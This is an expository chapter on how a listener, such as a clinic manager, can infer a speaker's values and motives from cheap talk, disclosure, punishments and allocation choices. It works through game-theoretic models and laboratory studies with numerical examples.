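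In the standard example, the speaker knows a number $t$, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The listener hears a message and chooses an action $a$. The listener's payoff is $-(a-t)^2$ and the speaker's is $-(a-t-b)^2$, so the listener wants the action to match $t$ and the speaker wants it to be higher by $b$, the speaker's bias. In the clinic, $t$ could be how much the colleague values the appointment system and $a$ the share of the budget that the manager gives it. The colleague wants somewhat more than the manager would give, but not unlimited money, perhaps because they would have to run whatever the money paid for. This limit makes communication possible, because a colleague who wanted all the money whatever $t$ was would always make the same claim.

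Exact figures don't work even here. If the manager believed them, a colleague at 0.5 would say $0.5 + b$. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the speaker divides the scale into intervals and reveals, in effect, only which interval $t$ is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one.)

To find the intervals, call the cut-offs $t_0 = 0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$. A manager who knows only that $t$ is between $t_{i-1}$ and $t_i$ does best to choose the midpoint. A colleague exactly at a cut-off has to be indifferent between the messages on either side of it, because otherwise colleagues just next to the cut-off would switch messages. Their ideal action, $t_i + b$, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints:

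$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

This rearranges to

$$t_{i+1} - t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b$$

so each interval is longer by $4b$ than the one below it. If the lowest has length $t_1$, then $N$ intervals fill the scale when

$$N t_1 + 2bN(N-1) = 1$$

Since $t_1$ has to be positive, $N$ intervals fit only if $2bN(N-1) < 1$.

With $b = 1/20$, three intervals fit, and $t_1$ is $(1 - 0.6)/3 = 2/15$. The second interval is $1/5$ longer than the first and ends at $7/15$, and the third runs from there to 1. The manager chooses $1/15$, $3/10$ or $11/15$, depending on the message. Four intervals don't fit, because $2bN(N-1)$ would be 1.2, which is more than 1. When $b$ is $1/4$ or more, not even two fit, and the manager learns nothing.

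| Bias $b$ | Most messages that the manager can tell apart | Share of the variance in $t$ that they remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 96% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 81% |
| 1/8 | 2 | 56% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 0% |

The intervals are longest at the top because the colleague wants to push the manager's action upwards. With $b = 1/20$, the highest message covers more than half the scale and the lowest covers less than a seventh. A modest claim is therefore much more precise than a strong one, which fits the earlier results about statements against interest.

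The same situation usually has several equilibria. With $b = 1/20$, another equilibrium has two messages and a cut-off at $2/5$. What economists call babbling is always an equilibrium too. The colleague picks words at random and the manager ignores them, and each party's behaviour makes sense given the other's. Crawford and Sobel show that, under certain assumptions, both parties would prefer the equilibrium with the most messages if they had to choose before the colleague learned $t$. But the theory doesn't guarantee that they will reach it, or determine which words go with which interval. "Greatly" could mean the lowest interval, as long as both parties understood this.

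### When the listener doesn't know the bias

So far, the manager has known how biased the colleague is. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a listener who has to learn from experience whether a speaker is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may give accurate information for a while to earn trust, then use that trust to mislead the listener when enough is at stake.

This makes a good record less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the manager initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague is a friend, who always tells the truth, and then receives ten accurate reports about small matters. If an enemy would have been accurate half the time, the chance that the colleague is a friend rises to 99.9%. If an enemy building a reputation would have been accurate 80% of the time, it rises only to 90%. If an enemy would have told the truth on every small matter, it stays at 50%.

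Concern for reputation can also make an adviser lie to a listener whose interests they share. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who may be good, with the same interests as the listener, or bad, always wanting the same decision regardless of the evidence. Suppose the manager asks someone outside the project whether to fund the appointment system, and a bad adviser would always want it funded. The manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is good. The adviser has private evidence that is right 75% of the time, and the manager later finds out whether funding was the right decision.

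If good advisers report their evidence honestly and bad ones always say "fund it", Morris's formulas give the following probabilities that the adviser is good.

| Advice | Advice turns out right | Advice turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Fund it" | 43% | 20% |
| "Don't fund it" | 100% | 100% |

An honest adviser who recommends funding and turns out to be right still loses credibility, because bad advisers recommend funding more often. An adviser who says "don't fund it" gains credibility even when wrong. So even a good adviser who isn't vain has a reason to say "don't fund it" now, whatever the evidence, if they want the manager to listen to them on more important matters later.

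Morris proves that if the later decisions matter enough, the first piece of advice conveys no information. As more good advisers say "don't fund it" to protect themselves, the manager reacts less to those words. Saying them falsely then does less harm, so good advisers say them more often. Bad advisers lose their reason to say "fund it", because it would damage their reputation and the manager wouldn't believe it anyway.

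The same behaviour would make statements against interest weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a manager who heard "low" could be 88% sure that the colleague valued the system little. If well-meaning colleagues who valued it highly said "low" half the time, to avoid looking greedy, that probability would fall to 64%.

Morris's result depends on the manager knowing which way a bad adviser would lean. If bad advisers want the manager to be wrong, rather than to fund the project, honest reports carry no penalty. An adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake is also more likely to stay honest. Judging advisers by what they say can also make bad advisers hold back, and it helps the manager identify them. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the information lost.

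Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, apply similar reasoning to financial analysts, who may want to inform investors or may have other incentives. They find that any uncertainty about these incentives rules out full disclosure, and that there are equilibria in which analysts report only broad categories, like those brokerages use. Under certain conditions, well-meaning analysts can credibly convey bad news about a company but never good news. Investors have to discount praise because an analyst who wants a higher share price will copy any report that raises it, but such an analyst has no reason to copy a bad report.

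Even unlimited evidence may not help if the speaker wants the listener to be wrong. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) studies a bad speaker who imitates what a good one would say if the truth were different. Suppose a good informant is right 70% of the time about whether a colleague cares, and a saboteur is deliberately wrong 70% of the time. If 70% of a long series of reports say that the colleague cares, then either the colleague cares and the informant is good, or the colleague doesn't care and the informant is a saboteur. If a manager initially thought there was a 50% chance that the colleague cares, their final probability that the colleague cares will equal their initial probability that the informant is good. Two such managers who initially trusted the informant to different degrees will never agree, however many reports they read.

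### Why disclosing a bias can backfire

A manager should want to know what a colleague stands to gain if the colleague would say the same things either way, because the manager can always ignore the extra information. But a colleague who knows that the manager knows may change what they say, and the manager may then be better off not knowing.

*When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarász, 2008) compares cheap talk in which the speaker must disclose their bias with cheap talk in which the listener has to guess it. In many cases, both parties can do better without disclosure.

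Suppose, with the payoffs used above, that half of all colleagues want the manager to spend 0.3 more than the manager would like, and half want 0.3 less because they dread the extra work. If the manager knows which kind a colleague is, the colleague cannot convey anything, since 0.3 is above the limit of $1/4$.

If the manager doesn't know whether a colleague wants more or less, two messages can be informative. The manager's responses to "high" and "low" are equally far from 0.5, and each colleague chooses the message whose response is closer to their ideal. Those who want more say "high" when $t$ is above 0.2, and those who want less say it when $t$ is above 0.8. Across both kinds of colleague, $t$ averages 0.66 after "high" and 0.34 after "low". Hearing the message reduces the variance in $t$ by 31%.

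Now suppose the manager discovers that the colleague wants more. If the colleague kept the same policy, "high" would mean 0.6 and "low" would mean 0.1. But the colleague would then rather say "high" whenever $t$ is above 0.05. The manager would have to lower both figures again, after which the colleague would always say "high". Without disclosure, the manager can't lower the figures for one kind of colleague without being unfair to the other, which stops this repeated lowering.

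According to Li and Madarász, when both possible biases run in the same direction, hiding them still lets the more biased speaker communicate more precisely. Managers still have reason to find out about a colleague's motives. If the colleague doesn't know what the manager has discovered, they have no reason to change how they communicate, so the manager gains the information without making the colleague less precise.

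Cain argues in a dissertation that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply, and may feel entitled to do so because they have warned their audience. If listeners then discount the advice too little, disclosure leaves them worse off.

### Selective truth

In cheap talk models, the listener can't check anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these models with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom started in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie.

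Suppose each project lead has a log of their unpaid hours on the project. They can show it to the manager or withhold it, but they can't forge it. Each log gets a score from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. If the manager treated a missing log as average, or 0.5, every lead who scored above 0.5 would show theirs. A missing log would then mean a score of 0.25 on average, so leads above 0.25 would show theirs too. This continues until the manager assumes that anyone who withholds a log scored 0. Economists call this unravelling. In equilibrium, the manager learns every score without relying on the leads' honesty or goodwill.

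The argument fails if some leads might not have a log. Let $p$ be the probability that a lead has one, and $s$ the score that the manager assigns to silence. Leads with scores above $s$ hand over their logs. Those who stay silent are the leads with no log, whose average is 0.5, and those who scored below $s$, whose average is $s/2$. In equilibrium,

$$s = \frac{(1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + p\,s\cdot\tfrac{s}{2}}{(1-p) + p\,s}$$

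When $p$ is 0.9, $s$ is 0.24, so a 10% chance of having no log lets leads hide nearly the worst quarter of scores. When $p$ is 0.5, $s$ rises to 0.41. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) show in a general model that complete truth-telling cannot be an equilibrium when there is uncertainty about what the speaker knows.

This hurts leads with nothing to hide. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers an expert who may be uninformed. A listener who doesn't know which way the expert leans treats silence as fairly neutral, which is correct when the expert really knows nothing. But if the listener knows that the expert wants a high action, silence makes them suspect bad news. With $p = 0.5$, a lead who never kept a log gets 0.41 instead of the 0.5 the manager would choose if they knew there was no log.

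Unravelling also works only if the listener knows which news would be bad for the speaker. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) shows that when the direction of an expert's bias is uncertain, some experts can get exactly the decision they want while disclosing only verifiable information. In the clinic, if some leads want a large budget and others a small one, a lead who leaves out a log could be hiding a high score or a low one.

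The listener also has to notice what the speaker has left out. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters in which a leader knew whether contributing to a joint project had a low, intermediate or high value. Leaders tended to be vague only when the value was intermediate, so a vague message indicated an intermediate value, but the other players failed to infer this.

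### What people do in laboratory games

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory with a simpler game. The speaker learned a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The listener then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The listener earned most by matching the speaker's number, while the speaker earned most if the listener's choice was above that number by a known amount $d$.

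In equilibrium, the speaker can reveal the exact number when $d$ is 0.5, but only babbling is possible when $d$ is 4. As the theory predicts, speakers revealed less as $d$ grew, and average earnings were close to those in the most informative equilibrium.

But speakers revealed more, and listeners relied on their messages more, than any equilibrium allowed. With $d = 4$, the message "5" should have carried no information in equilibrium. In 44% of the cases where speakers sent it, they had a 1; in 16%, a 3; in 29%, a 5; and in 11%, a 7 or 9. Cai and Wang found no clear sign that players learned to behave differently over 31 rounds.

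Cai and Wang explain this with a level-$k$ model, in which people differ in how deeply they reason about each other. A level-0 speaker tells the truth, and a level-0 listener believes it. A level-1 speaker exploits a trusting listener by naming the number they want the listener to choose. A level-1 listener expects this and subtracts $d$. A level-2 speaker anticipates the subtraction, and so on. The vigilant listener described earlier corresponds to level 1.

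The figures for "5" fit this account well. A level-1 speaker with a 1 would say "5", because 1 + 4 = 5, and so would a level-0 speaker with a 5. Those two cases make up 73% of the total. The account also predicts that a level-2 speaker will say "9" whatever their number, and "9" was by far the most common message. Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of players to a level.

A trusting listener who hears "5" chooses 5. So does a listener who expects babbling, since 5 is the average of all the numbers. A level-1 listener chooses 1. Under the payoff rule in the main sessions, and given the mix of speakers who sent "5", choosing 5 would earn about 70 points and choosing 1 about 69, while choosing 3 would earn about 80. The best response to this mix is therefore different from the best response to any one kind of speaker.

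Later experiments mostly support the finding that people reveal too much. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same among Taiwanese subjects, although behaviour came closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three numbers. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that the effect persists when players write their own messages, which suggests it is not just an artefact of making them choose from a fixed list.

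Experience has mixed effects on how much speakers reveal. Blume and colleagues describe a game in which, after forty rounds, speakers still revealed more than any equilibrium allowed. But in an experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016), two speakers with private biases sent messages to one listener and exaggerated more and more until communication broke down.

People might reveal too much because they dislike lying, because they care about the listener, or because they misjudge what the listener will do. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) tries to separate these explanations. Subjects played in teams of two and exchanged opinions about what to do, which gave evidence of what they expected from their opponents. They also knew whether a round counted towards their opponent's pay, and they reported private information in a separate task with no opponent.

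Most of the truthful speakers were doing what would pay them best, given what they expected the listener to do. Whether the opponent's pay was at stake made no detectable difference, and honesty in the task without an opponent poorly predicted honesty in the game. This last result weakens the earlier argument for an honesty penalty, which relied on Fischbacher and Heusi's similar task without an opponent, because people who report a draw honestly to an experimenter may behave differently when they are competing for a budget.

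But it doesn't rule out an honesty penalty. Blume and colleagues report that Wood fitted a model containing both honesty and limited reasoning to another set of games, and found that both could explain behaviour but limited reasoning mattered more. They also describe an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which speakers' pupils dilated more when they told bigger lies. The dilation could be a sign of guilt, or just of mental effort.

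### How many steps to model

In the points example that opened this section, suppose the manager hears "60". The manager's estimate of the true figure depends on how far ahead they think the colleague has reasoned.

| The colleague | Estimate if they dislike exaggerating | Estimate if they don't mind |
|---|---|---|
| tells the truth | 60 | 60 |
| expects the manager to believe everything | 55 | 50 |
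| expects the manager to correct for that | 52.5 | 40 |
| thinks one step further ahead | 51.25 | 30 |
| is in equilibrium with the manager | 50 | no exact estimate |

If a colleague has some aversion to exaggerating, the manager's first correction makes half the total adjustment and later ones change little, but without that aversion every extra step matters as much as the first. So a manager needs to worry about depth of reasoning mainly when they have little reason to expect honesty.

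With an equilibrium model, the manager doesn't have to guess a depth of reasoning. The model also correctly predicts that people reveal more when their interests are closer. But it is hard to use as a speaker model. The manager has to interpret one particular sentence, and the theory allows several equilibria, including babbling, without determining what any word means. It also assumes that the two parties understand each other's policies, which is unlikely when a colleague is asking a new manager for money.

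Models with limited depth start from the literal meaning of words, so they make predictions about actual sentences. But the manager needs to know how common each depth is, and this may vary between a clinic and a laboratory. These models can also predict too much lying. Both models of limited rationality that Minozzi and Woon tried predicted far more exaggeration than speakers used. The data also don't clearly require limited depth, because Cai and Wang also got a good fit from quantal response equilibrium, in which players have correct beliefs about each other but sometimes choose badly.

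For a single statement, the most sensible approach is probably to treat depth as another unknown, alongside values and motives. The manager gives some prior probability to truth-telling and to each of the first two or three steps, and averages over them. With equal weights on the first four rows of the table, the manager would read "60" as about 55 from a colleague who dislikes exaggerating and as 45 from one who doesn't mind it. The range of possible values is also much wider for the second colleague, so the manager should rely less on what they say.

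Equilibrium matters more when speakers have time to learn how the manager interprets them. If the manager awards a budget every year and always subtracts 5 from what the leads say, they will eventually notice and exaggerate more. The correction that worked in the first year will then be too small, and the manager should re-estimate it from what earlier winners turned out to care about.

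## Inferring values from sanctions, choices and other values

People also make value judgements without saying anything. Suppose a supervisor at the clinic takes away a receptionist's Saturday shifts for letting a patient jump the queue. A new manager who sees this learns something about how serious queue-jumping is at the clinic. But the supervisor may have done it out of dislike for the receptionist, or to get the Saturday shifts, which pay extra. As with statements, the manager has to infer the value judgement and the motive together.

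### A model of punishment

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, model an observer who sees how an authority responds to an act. The observer assumes that the authority compares possible responses $p$, including doing nothing, by adding up three consequences:

$$U(p) = \alpha_{\text{self}}\,U_{\text{self}}(p) + \alpha_{\text{target}}\,U_{\text{target}}(p) + \alpha_{\text{justice}}\,U_{\text{justice}}(p)$$

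The published formula also has two constants that put the terms on a common scale. $U_{\text{self}}$ is what the authority gains or loses by the response, and its weight, $\alpha_{\text{self}}$, measures the authority's selfishness from 0 to 1. $U_{\text{target}}$ is the harm to the person punished, written as a negative number. Its weight runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and measures the authority's bias for or against that person. A negative weight means the authority likes to see them suffer, and a positive weight means it wants to protect them.

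$U_{\text{justice}}$ measures proportionality. It depends on how harsh the response is for the act in question:

$$h(p) = a\,\text{harm}(p) - b\,\text{wrongness} + c, \qquad U_{\text{justice}}(p) = \begin{cases} h(p) & \text{if } h(p) \le 0 \\ -k\,h(p) & \text{if } h(p) > 0 \end{cases}$$

A fitting response has $h = 0$ and scores highest. Responses that are too lenient or too harsh score lower, and the constant $k$ sets how much worse it is to be too harsh. The authority picks a response with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,U(p))$. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to get a joint posterior over the act's wrongness and the three weights.

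Observers can learn about an act's wrongness from the response only because of the justice term. An authority that gave this term no weight would respond to every act the same way, just as a speaker with no benevolence and no honesty penalty makes the same claim whatever the truth.

A small version with made-up numbers shows how the parts interact. Let the harm be 0, 0.5 or 1, let the act be either harmless (0) or seriously wrong (1) with equal probability, and let $U_{\text{justice}}$ be minus the gap between harm and wrongness. With $\beta = 2$, the manager's probability that queue-jumping is seriously wrong becomes:

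| What the manager knows about the supervisor | After a harsh punishment | After no punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Cares fully about justice, neutral | 88% | 12% |
| Cares fully about justice, friend of the receptionist (bias 0.5) | 93% | 19% |
| Cares fully about justice, rival of the receptionist (bias −0.5) | 81% | 7% |
| Cares a quarter as much about justice, neutral | 62% | 38% |

Punishment by a friend is the equivalent of a statement against interest, and so is a rival's decision to let something pass.

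If the manager already knows how wrong an act is, the punishment also gives evidence about how much the supervisor cares about justice. Suppose the manager thinks a neutral supervisor is equally likely to give justice full weight or a quarter of full weight. A harsh punishment for a serious wrong raises the probability of full weight from 50% to 61%, while the same punishment for a harmless act lowers it to 26%.

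### What observers learn from punishment

Radkani and colleagues tested the model on American adults, using imaginary societies so that participants would have no prior opinions about the acts. In one scenario, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's jats. Participants rated how wrong the act was and the authority's justice, bias and selfishness on seven-point scales, before and after learning of each possible response.

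The first study had 358 participants. Some scenarios described the authority as caring about justice or as not particularly caring. Others described the act as wrong, somewhat wrong or not wrong, and one kind gave neither kind of information. When participants trusted the authority and knew nothing about the act, they rated it 1.3 points more wrong after a punishment than after no punishment, and a harsh punishment added about 0.6 points to the effect of a mild one. Radkani and colleagues write that punishment failed to communicate wrongness when the authority cared little about justice. But their coefficients suggest that the 1.3-point effect shrank by only about 0.6 points, so people still rated the act as more wrong after punishment by an authority they didn't much trust.

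When participants already knew that the act was wrong, they learned about the authority instead. They rated an authority that punished 2.2 points more concerned with justice than one that did nothing. When the act was not wrong, they rated an authority that punished about 1.5 points less concerned with justice than one that did nothing.

The second study, with 535 participants, made the authority an ally of the target, a competitor or neither. Participants learned more about wrongness when an ally punished or a competitor held back, as in the table above. This effect was clear when they knew nothing about the authority's sense of justice, but only marginal (p = 0.057) when they had read that the authority cared about justice.

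In the third study, 361 participants read about punishments that went against the authority's interests, served them or did neither. Participants saw an authority that acted against its own interests as less selfish and more just. But the authority's self-interest made no difference to how wrong they judged the act to be.

That null result is weak evidence that people ignore self-interest when they judge wrongness. Every scenario in the third study already made clear whether the act was wrong, and punishment moved participants' ratings by less than 0.2 points on average, so there was very little effect for self-interest to change. In the model, a gain that grows with the severity of the punishment has the same effect as a dislike of the target, so it should make punishment weaker evidence of wrongness when the observer is unsure about the act. None of the studies combined an act whose wrongness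 was uncertain with an authority that stood to gain, which is the supervisor's situation if they want the Saturday shifts.

Radkani and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to the first study and used it unchanged to predict the second and third. They compared their model with regressions that used the harm to the target, with or without the authority's own gain, to predict each belief separately. Each figure below is a correlation between predicted and actual changes in belief, averaged over scenarios.

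| Belief | First study, on scenarios left out of the fitting | Second and third studies | Best of these regressions, second and third studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Authority's care for justice | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Authority's bias | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The low figure for selfishness in the first study is unsurprising, because the authority never gained or lost anything by punishing. The model also failed to predict two patterns. Participants thought an authority was more just if it acted against its own interest, however fitting the punishment was, and more selfish if it was unjust, whatever it stood to gain. The model has a separate prior for each motive. Observers who expect selfish people to be unjust as well would show both patterns, so a manager's prior should probably link the two.

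### When everyone sees the same punishments

In the fourth study, participants saw the authority harshly punish four people for daxing on four consecutive days. One group of 57 had read that daxing was harmful and wrong. Another group of 52 knew nothing about daxing but believed that the authority cared about justice. By the fourth day, these two groups' average ratings differed by only 0.05 points on wrongness and 0.3 on justice.

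Another group of 56 had read that daxing was harmless. After four punishments, this group still differed by 2.0 points on wrongness from the group that thought daxing was wrong. The two groups had also come to disagree about the authority, by 1.7 points, because each had used its view of daxing to interpret the punishments. Neither had known anything about the authority's motives at the start. The groups diverged as trusting and suspicious managers do when they hear the same statement, except that the groups began with the same view of the authority and different views of daxing.

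Nobody in these studies came to think better of an act because the authority had punished it. Radkani and colleagues point out that observers would do so only if they believed the authority gains by suppressing good acts. Some employees believe this about their managers, and many citizens about their governments.

The participants judged imaginary authorities that had no reason to perform for them, but real authorities often do have one. Radkani and colleagues cite evidence that people withhold a deserved punishment if it would make them look selfish, and that they adapt punishments to their audience's preferences. A supervisor who knows that the new manager is watching may punish the receptionist to look strict. The punishment is then partly a message to the manager, who needs to add a term to the formula for what the supervisor gains by being seen to punish.

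### Reading motives from choices about money

Choices about who gets what are simpler than punishments because nobody has done anything wrong, but what they reveal still depends on the alternatives. Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides's *Rational inferences about social valuation* gives the example of a woman who grabs your scarf. You have reason to be angry if she uses it to wipe tomato juice off her face, but much less reason if she uses it as a tourniquet for her bleeding child. Both uses ruin the scarf, but only the first shows that she cares little about you.

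In their model, a person choosing between payoffs maximises $\pi_{\text{self}} + w\,\pi_{\text{other}}$, with some noise, where $w$ is the weight they put on the other person's payoff. Participants saw an imaginary acquaintance make two choices between money for themselves and money for the participant, and then predicted five more. Their average predictions correlated at 0.978 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer in a sample of 63, and at 0.988 in a second sample of 67.

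Participants' predictions depended on the individual sacrifices an acquaintance had made, not just on the total the participant received. For example, two of the acquaintances each gave up \$14 in total so that the participant could have \$125. One had passed up \$29 to give the participant \$29, which takes real concern, and the ideal observer's estimate of their $w$ was 1.53. The other had made only small sacrifices that gave the participant much more, such as \$5 to give \$35, and their estimate was 1.04. Participants' anger also reflected differences of this kind, and was greatest towards someone who took \$1 for themselves instead of letting the participant have \$35. Gratitude depended mostly on how much money the participant received.

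Quillien and colleagues also asked the second sample to predict what acquaintances would choose, without having seen any of their choices. These predictions implied an average expected $w$ of 0.55. In the vigilance model, this corresponds to a benevolence of about 0.35, which is a more plausible starting point for a colleague than a figure measured on strangers. However, the estimate reflects only what people expect of their acquaintances, and no real money was at stake.

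### Altruism, envy and guilt

A single weight can't distinguish between different reasons for giving. A colleague may share a bonus because they want others to do well, or because they feel uncomfortable having more than anyone else. Stanley and colleagues developed the Utility Bayesian Model to separate such motives. Its observer starts with a probability distribution over the weights in another person's utility function and revises it after each choice. One version of the function is

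$$U = V_s\,\pi_s^{\gamma} + V_o\,\pi_o^{\gamma} - e\,\max(\pi_o - \pi_s,\,0)^{\gamma} - g\,\max(\pi_s - \pi_o,\,0)^{\gamma}$$

where $\pi_s$ and $\pi_o$ are the chooser's and the other person's payoffs. $V_s$ is self-interest and $V_o$ is altruism. Envy, $e$, is a dislike of being behind, and guilt, $g$, is a dislike of being ahead. The exponent $\gamma$ allows large amounts to matter more or less than in proportion to their size.

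Researchers have often studied these motives with dictator games, in which one player divides a fixed sum with another who has no say. A fixed sum makes the motives hard to separate, because every point given to the other player also narrows the gap. For example, suppose two choosers both have $V_s = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, but one has altruism of 0.4 and no guilt, while the other has guilt of 0.2 and no altruism. With six points to divide, both prefer 5 for themselves and 1 for the other player to an equal split, by the same margin of 1.2. Their choices will not distinguish them for any fixed sum, as long as neither gets less than the other player.

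Stanley and colleagues therefore had people choose between two allocations, with all four payoffs drawn at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible games. Some of these games easily distinguish the altruist from the guilty chooser. For example, if the options are 3 points each, or 3 for the chooser and 5 for the other player, the altruist prefers the second and the guilty chooser has no preference.

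Even with varied payoffs, choices can't identify all four weights in the linear formula ($\gamma = 1$) if all four are free. Adding any number to self-interest and guilt and subtracting it from altruism and envy leaves the utility of every possible allocation unchanged. For example, the altruist above is indistinguishable from someone with self-interest of 1.4, no altruism, guilt of 0.4 and envy of −0.4, who likes being behind. Stanley and colleagues state that splitting the comparison between players into envy and guilt makes both weights identifiable, which is wrong in this case. When all four weights are free, only the curvature in the exponents can separate the motives.

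This matters for one of Stanley and colleagues' main findings. In their experiment, 73 students alternated between choosing and predicting each other's choices. The best of 526 formulas gave average weights of 0.68 for self-interest, 0.05 for altruism, 0.02 for envy and 0.26 for guilt. Stanley and colleagues conclude that guilt outweighs envy, contrary to most earlier research. That formula does have exponents, and in simulations the weights it recovered correlated with the true weights at between 0.60 for guilt and 0.86 for altruism. But it recovered two of its three exponents poorly, with correlations below 0.4, and a formula with a different kind of curvature fitted about half of the students better.

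As a check, they compared an envious and a guilt-heavy chooser using a linear formula. The guilt-heavy one fitted the students better where self-interest was high and altruism low, and the envious one fitted better where self-interest was low and altruism high. The redundancy in the linear formula predicts this pattern, since moving 0.5 from altruism to self-interest turns the envious chooser into the guilt-heavy one. So the check can't show which description is right.

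With the linear formula, we can identify only the total weight on the other person's payoff in each position: $V_o + g$ when the chooser is ahead and $V_o - e$ when behind. If we ignore the exponents, the average weights above give totals of 0.30 when ahead and 0.03 when behind. This difference doesn't depend on how we divide the weight between altruism and guilt, and it means a single value for benevolence can be misleading. On these figures, $\lambda$ would be about 0.4 for a speaker who is better off than the listener and 0.04 for one who is worse off.

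The same caution applies to the finding that a third of the students had negative altruism, which Stanley and colleagues suggest could be read as malice. Whenever someone with altruism of −0.1 and guilt of 0.3 is ahead, they still help the other player.

Their nine-to-one ratio of self-interest to altruism, which earlier suggested a $\lambda$ of 0.1 towards strangers, is also not very reliable. It averages the individual ratios of 30 students, after excluding those with negative weights, and a few students with almost no altruism can raise such an average a lot. The same 30 students put an average of 75.5% of their combined weight on themselves, which is closer to three to one and implies a $\lambda$ of about 0.25.

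In another experiment, 83 people watched four programmed characters choose and then predicted their choices. A single choice was seldom enough to identify a character. The utilitarian, the selfish and the competitive character would all take an option that gave them 4 more points and the other player 2 more. Of these three, only the competitive one would give up 2 points to make the other player lose 4. A model that placed characters on a continuous scale of self-interest and altruism predicted people's guesses much better (a total error of 5,811) than the best of more than 15,000 models that sorted them into a few types (about 8,470). People seem to think of others as selfish to different degrees, so a speaker model with only "candid" and "self-interested" colleagues is coarser than the reasoning it represents. This comparison covered only self-interest and altruism, so it doesn't show that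 people can separate guilt from altruism either.

### Predicting one value from another

A manager will never see colleagues make choices about most of the things they care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls inferring these unobserved values the value generalisation problem, and argues that it is easier than AI safety researchers tend to assume. You have probably never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but you can be confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, because a scorpion threatens their health and you can assume they value their health.

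On this view, we value most things for what they lead to. The value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other outcomes $x_i$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \big[V(x_i) - V(\neg x_i)\big]\big[P(x_i \mid o) - P(x_i \mid \neg o)\big]$$

This formula is a rearranged form of the published one, whose full version uses causal probabilities instead of conditional ones. Suppose Miriam would give up 10 units of value to avoid the flu, and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. The vaccine is worth 10 × 0.12 = 1.2 to her. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. The outcomes in the sum must not cause one another. If flu would make Miriam miss work, the 10 units already include the missed work, and listing it separately would count it twice.

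This suggests a solution to the lava problem. If a robot knew that Alice wanted it in working order and that lava destroys robots, it could infer the penalty she forgot to write down. The argument also counts against applying the main theorem of Marklund and colleagues to human values. If values have the structure de Font-Reaulx describes, knowledge about one outcome often carries over to others.

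The paper has no experiments, and its examples are easy. Nearly everyone values health, so the prediction about the scorpion requires no specific knowledge of Macron's cousin. Predictions about one person's unusual preferences are harder for several reasons.

The observer has to know what the person believes as well as what they value. If Miriam thinks vaccines cause flu, the formula gives the vaccine a negative value. De Font-Reaulx raises a related question about someone who smokes only because they believe it is harmless. Should an AI system help with what this person wants, or with what they would want if they knew smoking was harmful?

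The formula also doesn't specify $r(o)$. De Font-Reaulx lists fast cars, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem among the things people value, and argues that their variety is less of an obstacle than it seems. But if people value many such things for their own sake, the observer has to learn each of them separately. And when an outcome serves one value and harms another, the observer needs to know how much each matters to the person. For example, opening the clinic in the evening would shorten waiting times but take away the staff's free evenings. A manager who knows only that a colleague cares about both can't tell whether the colleague would support it.

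Working backwards is less certain again. Miriam may get vaccinated to avoid the flu, to protect her father, or because her employer insists.

De Font-Reaulx criticises inverse reinforcement learning for treating the vaccine itself as rewarding and so missing its connection with flu. The criticism is fair for programs that attach rewards only to observed acts. But the method usually includes a model of what each act leads to, and if that model includes the flu, "Miriam wants to avoid the flu" is one of the candidate reward functions.

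### When the known values come from a self-serving report

All of this assumes that the observer starts from values that someone has "accurately" elicited, but the colleague who wants the budget has a reason to misreport their values.

Suppose the colleague says that short waiting times are worth 10 to them, when the true figure is 2. The manager believes that opening in the evening would raise the chance of short waits by 40 percentage points, and knows that losing evenings would be worth −1.5 to the colleague. The manager therefore predicts that the colleague would welcome evening opening, valuing it at 0.4 × 10 − 1.5 = 2.5. The colleague would actually oppose it, because its true value to them is 0.4 × 2 − 1.5 = −0.7.

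The same error affects every prediction that depends on waiting times. The manager may infer a long list of consistent values that describe a colleague devoted to patients, all from one sentence by someone who wanted money. The consistency of these values is no evidence that the description is accurate, because the manager derived them all from the same report.

The remedy is to carry the uncertainty into the next inference. In the main example, after a single statement of "high", there was a 72% chance that the colleague really placed a high value on the appointment system. If the same odds apply here, the manager should assign a 28% chance to the colleague opposing evening opening.

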